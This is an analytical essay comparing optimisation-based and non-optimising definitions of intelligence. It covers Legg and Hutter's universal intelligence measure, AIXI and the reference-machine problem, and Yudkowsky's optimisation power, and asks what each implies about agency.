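# Definitions of intelligence with and without optimisation, and what they imply about agency

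## What a definition of intelligence does, and the terms it needs

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Many definitions are optimisation-based, meaning they measure intelligence by how far a system moves outcomes up some ranking, such as reward or preference. Non-optimising definitions measure how accurately a system predicts, how efficiently it learns or how wide a range of things it can represent, without specifying whether it steers outcomes in any direction.

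People both model the world and want things from it, so the difference is easier to ignore in them than in a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. If intelligence means achieving goals, a superintelligence has goals by definition. If it means modelling the world well, a superintelligence might be an extraordinary forecaster that is not trying to bring anything about. Agency, the property of selecting actions in pursuit of goals, seems to follow from the goal-based definition but to need a separate argument under the modelling one. Whether it does follow depends on whose goals the definition refers to.

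### What the collected definitions share

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from reference works and expert groups, psychologists, and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

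The collection is less uniform than that sentence suggests. Nine of its eighteen entries from AI researchers contain the word "goal", compared with two of the thirty-five from psychologists, who write more often about learning, judgement and adaptation. Some entries mention no aim at all. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. R. W. Young defined it as the faculty that perceives order in a situation previously thought disordered. Cyril Burt wanted testers to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry, which excludes motivation from what they measure.

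Legg and Hutter (2007) reply to several definitions of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that states their own definition mathematically. They object that Terman's definition only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and that one equating intelligence with knowledge might have to count a library as intelligent. They argue that their own definition already implicitly includes reasoning, planning and learning, because these capacities help an agent achieve its goals. Even if they do help, it does not follow that whatever has these capacities also has goals.

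They also argue that, although an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) similarly allows that intelligence may be partly "contemplative", but says there seems to be no way to measure it without goal-driven behaviour, so for practicality every environment in its framework gives a reward. This is a reasonable point about testing, because an examiner needs some standard of success, but the system being tested need not share that standard.

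### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter supply most of the formal vocabulary. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent sends back an action *a*. This produces a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The environment, μ, is the corresponding rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Since the environment determines when reward arrives, choosing an environment also sets the agent's task.

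They illustrate the model with a coin game. Each round, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Fair coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. The policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and "always guess two" earns 25. If the coins lean heavily towards heads, a policy that tracks the results and adjusts its guess will eventually earn more than "always guess one".

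For Legg and Hutter, an agent is formally just a policy, and it can be anything from a human pushing buttons to an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e. Their formula would score that algorithm even though it does not pursue reward. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) adds the slightly stronger requirement that an agent sense and act in a continuing loop, so that its outputs influence its later inputs. A system can meet either description and still lack agency in the sense of selecting actions in pursuit of a goal.

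The bit also recurs across the definitions as a unit of measurement. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so ten bits single out one among 1,024. Legg and Hutter use bits to measure the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Each extra bit halves that environment's weight in universal intelligence, their measure of expected reward summed over all computable environments.

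### Whose goal it is

Suppose a pocket calculator gets full marks on an arithmetic exam. The examiner's mark scheme supplies both the goal and the ranking of outcomes from bad to good. The calculator does nothing to get into the exam, keep its battery charged or check its work. Right answers are the evaluator's goal, which is a goal that whoever does the measuring chooses and uses only to assess performance. A system's own goal is one that the system itself pursues across situations, so its behaviour outside the exam should also show evidence of that goal.

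Animal experiments involve both kinds of goal. Legg and Hutter write that an animal's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, perhaps to get more treats, but flexible in a broader sense, because earning the treat may require solving "a puzzle of our choosing". The experimenter wants the puzzle solved, but the animal wants the treat, so it should lose interest in the puzzle soon after the treats stop.

The two kinds of goal are easy to confuse. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties: motivation, predictive ability, understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They examine five established definitions and conclude that prediction alone satisfies none of them, since a purely predictive model doesn't order states into good and bad. But they also say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively,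 and a human sets the goals in their main thought experiment, so motivation in their sense can come from outside the system. They also argue only that the four properties together are enough to satisfy each of the five definitions. This leaves open whether motivation is necessary, which their conclusion depends on, and an examiner can supply the ordering of states that a purely predictive model lacks.

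Training makes the distinction harder to draw, because developers use rewards and error scores both to shape a system and to grade it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), non-binding guidance on which systems fall under the EU's AI Act, distinguish a system's internal "objectives" from its external "intended purpose". A corporate assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and the purpose of helping one department with its work. Under the guidelines, explicit objectives include a cost function or cumulative reward that the developer encodes.

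That is workable for a regulator, but it treats the training target as something the system has. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes this for deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error. It argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines recognise, seek and put away trash, and the trained agent need not pursue the reward itself. If this is right, a training reward starts out as an evaluator's goal, and we need evidence to show that the system has adopted that goal.

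Such evidence is possible in principle. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the idea that a reward-seeking model aims at whatever it believes its grader rewards, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes. But changing that belief alone is not enough to show reward-seeking. If researchers teach a model that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in code, and the model begins to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like them too. The method therefore makes the grader's wishes conflict with other people's and checks which the model follows.

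Researchers disagree about how definite an answer any such test can give. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because to say that a system has a goal is only to say how well some formal model fits it. Even so, a weaker form of the distinction between the two kinds of goal seems to hold. For example, supposing that a calculator wants full marks doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict from its circuitry.

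*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents two theses that are central to debates about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" there to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as its own survival. Both theses describe agents that already have final goals, and neither implies that a highly intelligent system must have one. An argument that superintelligence would escape human control therefore has to support that premise separately.

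### What makes one definition better than another

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, faced a similar confusion in 1950 over the word "probability". He called replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one "explication". He held that we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival, but that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right. He proposed four criteria: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang (2019) applied them to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Chen (2026) uses them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* to compare six candidate definitions, then proposes his own, based on prediction and the ability to benefit from it.

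Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, Chen's example, fails the similarity requirement, however exact the stopwatch. The match need not be perfect. Zoologists replaced the everyday notion of fish, which included whales and seals, with a narrower one that served biology better. Wang adds that a definition must apply to an ordinary human without making non-human intelligence impossible, and that it should respect the fact that most people do not call a sorting or arithmetic program intelligent. This last condition counts against any definition under which the calculator scores too highly.

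Chen judges that "the ability to solve complex problems" does badly on exactness, because what counts as complex varies from one solver to the next. A concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to state general laws, as they do with temperature. For intelligence, Chen considers whether researchers can afford to test for it and whether the results carry over to real-world performance. Simplicity matters least and is mainly used to break ties.

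The criteria conflict with each other. Defining intelligence as speed at solving 1,000 equations would be simple and exact, but far from what people mean by the word. Wang accepts that the weights researchers give the criteria are subjective and will differ, so two careful people could apply all four and still prefer different definitions.

Carnap concluded that people arguing about probability were using one word for two things, degree of confirmation and long-run relative frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. Intelligence could be in the same position, with one word used for both steering outcomes and modelling the world. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a wider split of this sort. Realists treat intelligence as a single capacity measurable in any system, and the paper cites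 Legg and Hutter's formula as an example. Pluralists see many capacities, each tied to its setting. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement goes unstated and that it changes how people read the same data. When larger models improve steadily across many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees better results on those tests. Realists tend to regard superintelligence as the main risk from AI, while pluralists expect different threats in different domains. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

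### Four test systems

Abstract comparisons of definitions go wrong easily, and it helps to try each one on a few concrete systems.

A thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heating on below a set point and turns it off above. It has observations, two actions and a one-line policy. Legg and Hutter give an example of a reward scheme that gives 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot. A thermostat could do well under that scheme without observing the reward. It brings about higher-ranked outcomes, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

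A chess engine of the classical kind searches through moves and replies, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most, and scores the positions it reaches. It can beat the best human players at one task and do nothing else. If someone changed the rules of chess, Legg and Hutter point out, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. The European Commission gives a chess program of this type as an example of a classical heuristic system, a category it places outside the legal definition of AI, on the ground that such programs apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. (The same guidelines list search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, so the boundary is not a clean one.)

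A pure sequence predictor reads a string of symbols and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Its outputs don't affect its later inputs. After 2, 4, 6, 8 it should favour 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter use this example to show that intelligence tests reward a preference for simple explanations. A predictor could have this preference perfectly without ever acting on anything. However, it stops being a pure predictor once people act on its forecasts, because its outputs then begin to influence the world that produces its next inputs.

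The last system is a language model that answers questions. Its developers first train it to predict text, which makes it similar to the sequence predictor, and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Several goals are involved in its training and use: the user's request, the benchmark, the training reward and the purpose for which a company deploys it. None of these establishes whether the model has a goal of its own. When it answers wrongly, it may lack an ability or may have it and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by comparing a model's actual performance on a task with what full use of its capabilities would have achieved. A weak model that uses its capabilities fully therefore counts as more goal-directed than a strong one that uses only some of them, but the measure concerns only the goal that the tester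 sets.

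## Universal intelligence: reward earned across many environments

Universal intelligence condenses a policy's performance in every computable environment into a single number. It is probably the most fully developed optimisation-based definition, with enough proven theorems for us to check fairly precisely what it requires of the system it measures. Legg and Hutter first stated it informally, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), then defined each part mathematically in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

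### From the sentence to the formula

Universal intelligence treats achieving goals as collecting reward, so it needs a way to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that offers two actions, 0 and 1, and gives a reward equal to the number picked. One agent picks at random throughout. Another picks 0 for a hundred rounds, 1 for the next 4,900, and then picks at random. The random agent does better early on, the other does better in the middle, and in the long run they do equally well. Reinforcement learning researchers usually compare such agents using a discount rate, which shrinks later rewards by a fixed proportion each round, but an agent's intelligence score would then depend on the rate chosen. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that each environment determines how much early and late rewards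 count. The value of policy π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" becomes every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. A short program can compute the odds of each coin toss, even though no program can generate a typical endless run of tosses.

To combine the results, Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its simplicity. They measure an environment's complexity, K(μ), as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. This quantity is known as Kolmogorov complexity. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and the universal intelligence of a policy is

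Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. For example, the accepted programs could be 1, 01 and 001. This rule keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total, so some environments have to count for less than others. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to guess how it works, and if simple environments carry more weight, an agent that tries simple explanations first will tend to earn more. Simple is not the same as easy, since an environment with very intricate rules would be trivially easy if it gave full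 reward whatever the agent did.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this formula are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero if infinitely many environments share a finite total. Another of his results shows why some bias is necessary. If finite environments never return to the same state, and all those with the same number of states get equal weight, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that gives a high reward for some action in some state, there is another that differs only in giving a low reward for it, and an agent that never sees the state again cannot use what it learned there. For learning to raise an agent's score, the weights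 have to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. This supports favouring regularity, but not the particular weight 2^(−K).

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
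|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist. If it earned 0.57 in each environment instead of 0.6, it would score 0.499, less than the specialist, which fails two of the three tests. A specialist that did well only in C would score just 0.125.

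The chess computer Deep Blue specialises in a game whose rules take a fairly long program to state. If that program ran to 1,000 bits, a perfect chess record would add no more than 2^(−1000) to the score, so Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue very low. They contrast it with an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, follows the table 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This crude agent can exploit some regularity in almost any environment, and it beats an agent that acts purely at random. A version that remembers the last two rounds does better still. A thermostat, which applies the same rule everywhere and learns nothing, would do well only in environments that happen to reward its rule.

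These orderings are sensible, but they depend on a narrow range of environments. Hibbard points out that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a rival way of comparing agents, likewise objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. Timing makes this worse, because a lucky early move in a simple environment may count for more than sustained good play in a hard one.

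### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the policy that maximises this measure, and called it AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, each weighted by 2^(−K). As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them (this is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction). It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action under the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one.

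In the three-environment example, suppose that AIXI's observations have ruled out A. The weights of B and C are in the ratio two to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Going left would earn 0.3 in B and 0.9 in C, and going right would earn 0.6 in B and nothing in C. The expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, so AIXI goes left, even though right would earn more in B, the more probable environment.

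AIXI scores highest because it maximises the same weighted sum that defines the score. Since expected reward is additive, a policy's weighted total over all environments equals its expected reward in a single environment that mixes them in the same proportions, and AIXI is the best policy for that mixture. It need not be the best in each environment separately. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI eventually outperforms it as the set gets broader.

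Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly, and develops a practical substitute. One natural approach is to generate environment programs from random bits and average an agent's rewards across them. A particular ten-bit program turns up about once in 1,024 attempts, and longer programs turn up less often, so the average already gives simpler environments more weight.

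Uncomputability alone seems tolerable in a definition, as long as approximations improve with effort. A more awkward problem is that K ignores running time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict, and that AIXI incurs no penalty for this computation. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, since we don't usually call a short program simple if it takes an enormous time to finish.

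### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, because an operation that takes one instruction on one machine may take many on another. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. Mathematicians can ignore this constant for many purposes, but the intelligence measure uses K in an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

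On a machine where A took 3 bits and C took 1, the specialist in the worked example would score 0.125 instead of 0.5. The generalist, which earned 0.57 everywhere, would still score 0.499, so it would move from just behind the specialist to far ahead, even though neither system had changed.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2006 that relative scores could shift in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Hibbard then showed that without this restriction, a reference machine can be built to favour any chosen environment. To favour chess, for example, the machine runs chess when given the one-bit program "1". Programs that begin with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 run forever without producing anything, and every ordinary program has eleven 0s added in front. Chess then has a weight of one half and all other environments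 together have less than a thousandth, so Deep Blue would score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a stronger result using AIXI. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they choose a universal Turing machine whose prior gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out whether deviating would end its rewards. They call this a "dogmatic prior". They also show that "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine, and that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure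 is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter argue that a repair allowing only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with short programs would just move the choice to the standard machine. Their figures suggest that this repair might not even exclude the worst cases. For a threshold of one thousandth, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The extra length in the other direction grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, which is very low for "do nothing".

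These proofs show that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines unnatural. A capable general learner may well outscore Deep Blue on any machine that a programmer would choose for other reasons. However, nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, which looked for a stable average over all machines that simulate one another, but no such average exists. Hibbard prefers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set minimum and maximum program lengths. That gives a usable test, but it openly builds in assumptions about what our world is like. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes these proofs about machines to show that complexity is itself a matter of interpretation, but theorems about badly chosen machines don't seem enough to establish that.

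Prediction suffers much less from this problem. The bound on the number of mistakes a Solomonoff predictor makes depends on the complexity of the sequence, and changing the machine adds only a constant to that bound. The constant may be large, but the predictor sees the right answer after each guess and eventually recovers from a bad start. An agent learns only about the paths it takes, so a mistaken belief that a path is bad can last forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration alleviates AIXI's failure to learn to act optimally. Leike and Hutter agree, but warn that one such method requires actions already known to be probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the evaluator still has to choose a machine for calculating the score.

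### Skill that earns no reward

The reference machine affects how much weight each environment gets. A separate difficulty is deciding what counts as success within an environment. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", a policy that minimises expected reward. Replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one twin into the other, so getting the lowest possible score takes exactly as much skill as getting the highest. A person who could reliably force a grandmaster to checkmate them would score zero, but would need to understand chess extremely well.

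A system can have a great deal of control over its environment and still score low on universal intelligence. For example, a system might work out the rules of each environment it enters and then turn everything it can reach blue. If the rewards have nothing to do with colour, it may score no better than chance. Treating any large departure from a random player's score as a sign of skill would not solve this, because it would catch only systems that aim at reward or at its exact opposite. Universal intelligence also leaves out any task that no reward signal can express.

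Letting each system supply its own standard of success would not work either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the measure covers only agents whose utility is the reward from the environment, because otherwise it would favour agents whose utility functions have high values. An agent that assigned maximum utility to every outcome would score highest. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests avoiding the need to know the agent's utility function by averaging over many utility functions, with simpler ones weighted more. But a utility function and its reverse are about equally simple, so an agent's success by one standard would largely cancel its failure by the other. To detect the blue-painting system, the evaluator would need evidence of what it is steering towards, and the reward total provides very little.

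### Whether a high score requires agency

The evaluator chooses the environments, the weights and the rewards, which are everything in the formula except the policy π. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is strictly "an interpretation of the state of the environment". They say the most accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret that state and reward the agent, but that they include it in the environment for convenience. They do not put it in the agent, because an agent with complete control over its own reward could award itself the maximum. Chen identifies a related difficulty for definitions based on internal reward. These definitions can help explain behaviour we have already observed, but they do not let us measure intelligence directly.

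In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter already remark that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in the abstract, but with "no observable consequences". This is true of a system that produces no output, since nobody could test it, but not of every system without an objective. A program that printed accurate weather forecasts, with no preference about the weather or about being right, would have observable consequences that an evaluator could grade.

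A theorem from Leike and Hutter implies that a table listing AIXI's move for every possible history over a long enough opening period would score as close to AIXI as we like, because rewards in the distant future contribute very little to the total. After that period it could repeat a single action forever. No one could build a table of that size, but in principle a near-perfect score requires no deliberation when acting and no lasting aim.

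The measure still has some connection to goals, because a very high score seems to require behaviour that responds to reward as a reward-seeker's would. Suppose two environments have blank observations, and one rewards pressing left while the other rewards pressing right. A correct press earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A policy that always presses left earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. A policy that starts with left and switches if it receives nothing earns 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The environments differ only in their rewards, so no policy that ignores reward can do well in both. There are a great many such pairs among all computable environments. Even the giant table responds to reward in the required way, because the histories it lists include the rewards.

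A system's response to reward during a test shows only that its behaviour shifts towards whatever the evaluator rewards, not whether it would seek reward in other circumstances or protect its supply. Those are questions about the system's own goals, which Υ has no term for. The measure takes the system's policy as given and scores it against the evaluator's goal. At most, we might infer agency in the fuller sense from a high score, given other evidence about how the system achieved it.

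### Scoring a pure predictor

A pure sequence predictor can also get a score. Leike and Hutter use a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one. The rewards are scaled down over time so that the total stays finite. The predictor's output counts as its action, and the next bit of the sequence is its next observation, regardless of the prediction. If the predictor gives probabilities, the evaluator adds a rule that outputs the more likely bit. The predictor does not need the reward, because each observation already shows whether the last guess was right.

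A good predictor could score extremely well on tasks like this one. In the left-or-right environments, it would have no basis for choosing a button, since there is no sequence to continue and nothing connects its forecasts to the buttons. Its overall score would reflect how the evaluator translated its outputs into actions as much as it reflected the predictor itself.

AIXI can do badly at the same task. Leike and Hutter give it a dogmatic belief that it will lose all future reward if it deviates from a policy that gets only every third bit right. It therefore follows the policy and does worse than random guessing, even though its model of what it will observe can be excellent. If it cares only about the next reward, the possible loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choice, and it predicts well.

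So prediction and the pursuit of reward are separable parts of AIXI, even though the measure scores only their combined effect. Genewein and colleagues report recent results showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They argue that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited version of universal prediction, and that following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning and decision-making to produce a general agent. They leave open how far present models already learn to plan and make decisions implicitly when developers fine-tune them with rewards.

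### Recent uses and a proposed replacement for reward

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to arrange future AI systems on a single scale. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the gap with an ASI that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the theoretical upper limit of the scale.

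They say that their use of the score is "not literal", and that they don't need exact thresholds because intelligence on this measure is a continuum. They also allow that an evaluator could restrict the tasks to those of present and future human interest, though this would lose many of AIXI's guarantees. These are sensible precautions, but the reference-machine problem deserves more weight than they give it. They write that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, although it may matter in practice. Leike and Hutter show that it can also matter in theory, both for AIXI and for the measure itself.

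Their account also makes it harder to score an existing language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they argue that its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training method, scored on all the reward it earns over its lifetime. Assessing a trained model would require comparing it with an AIXI that had seen the same data.

Agency is still not part of the definition of ASI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI by performance on tasks, and a system could meet either definition while working only on the tasks that people gave it. The theoretical endpoint is a reward maximiser because the scale measures reward, so we can infer little from it about the motives of systems partway along the scale.

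In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) tries to remove the evaluator's arbitrary choice of reward by deriving one from the environment itself. The proposed reward is based on a quantity called intervention complexity and depends on a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. It has five properties that McCane regards as natural: it derives from the environment, applies universally, is minimal and sensitive, and prefers achievement. McCane then scores agents on two dimensions, how close they come to the best possible performance and how quickly they improve with experience. This would distinguish a slow learner that eventually excels from a fast one that soon stops improving, whereas Υ combines both dimensions into one number.

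The choice of resource also determines whether the result can be computed. McCane proves that the version based on counting actions can be computed in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The version based on program length can't be computed without an oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that no program could work out.

McCane presents the proposal as completing Legg and Hutter's framework without any external judgement of value. That seems too strong, since someone still has to choose the resource. A robot that moves a crate with three violent shoves uses fewer actions than one that takes ten gentle pushes, but it may use more energy, and nothing in the environment determines whether saving actions or saving energy matters more. Even if everyone agreed on the resource, the environment and the evaluator's choice of resource would determine the reward, and a system could score well without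 having adopted that standard as a goal.

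## Optimisation power: how small a target a system can hit

Under universal intelligence, a system that expertly turns everything blue gets no credit for it unless the evaluator rewards blue. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed a measure that instead ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences. He sketched it in *Optimization* and set it out more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure, optimisation power, is the improbability, in bits, of reaching an outcome at least as good by chance. The blue-painting system could score very highly, and so could AIXI's twin, which tries to get as little reward as possible.

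### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

To calculate optimisation power, an evaluator lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the system's preferences and finds what share of them are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The score of outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

A system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A system that exerts 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses a Toyota Corolla as an example of a tiny target. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a vehicle that works as well. A few would make a better one, so the Corolla is highly optimised but not optimal.

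Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, which is rarely realistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several versions of the measure, uses a default distribution p, the evaluator's beliefs about what would happen if the system did not act. The score becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ p(an outcome at least as good as x).

If a messy room has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being tidy by evening when left alone, a robot that tidies it scores 10 bits. If a cleaner tidies the room on half of all days anyway, the same robot scores 1 bit. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who knew everything, since nothing would surprise them. Another answered that the measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, so learning how the robot works does not lower its score. That seems right, but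 it makes the score depend heavily on the default distribution. A third commenter noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out such defaults is basically the whole problem.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks. Suppose any optimiser in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, a 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimiser being present, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

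Scores add up across independent tasks. A machine that puts an eight-state puzzle into its best state scores 3 bits, and solving two such puzzles scores 6, because the best pair of states is one of 64. Another commenter found it odd that running a puzzle-solver twice should make it more powerful, and suggested averaging over runs to measure the machine itself. Whether scores add also depends on how the machine ranks combinations. If it leaves both puzzles in their second-best state, it scores 2 bits on each, or 4 in total. But if it ranks pairs by the sum of the two positions, six of the 64 pairs are at least as good, and the joint score is only 3.4 bits.

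### From power to intelligence

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By that standard, evolution is stupid compared with people, because human engineers need far less time and material than a global ecosystem does, even though they cannot yet build a butterfly. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds breadth, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes two similar definitions from earlier AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the ability to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

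MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts Yudkowsky's phrase as a working definition. If two agents can shape the world to their preferences equally well, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently. MIRI admits that the definition is vague and suggests it could be sharpened by testing agents on a standard range of preferences and environments, with a penalty for resource use and more weight on the preferences and environments that people care about. Science would count for more than abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

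The article also calls Legg and Hutter's definition "optimization power", although only Yudkowsky's measure depends on the system's own preferences. If an evaluator assigns agents a standard range of preferences, the goals are again the evaluator's, and the resulting measure is close to universal intelligence with a penalty for resource use.

Dividing by resources also causes problems, because bits are logarithmic. A single random guess in a large space of outcomes scores about 1.44 bits on average. A systematic search that halves the possibilities at each step needs 20 steps to hit a one-in-a-million target, which is only 1 bit per step, so the guess looks more efficient. Making a million random guesses and keeping the best scores roughly 20 bits, and a second million adds just one more. If resources are left out altogether, the best algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search, as a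 commenter on *Optimization* observed. A usable definition needs a rule for weighing results against resources used, and different rules will rank the same systems differently.

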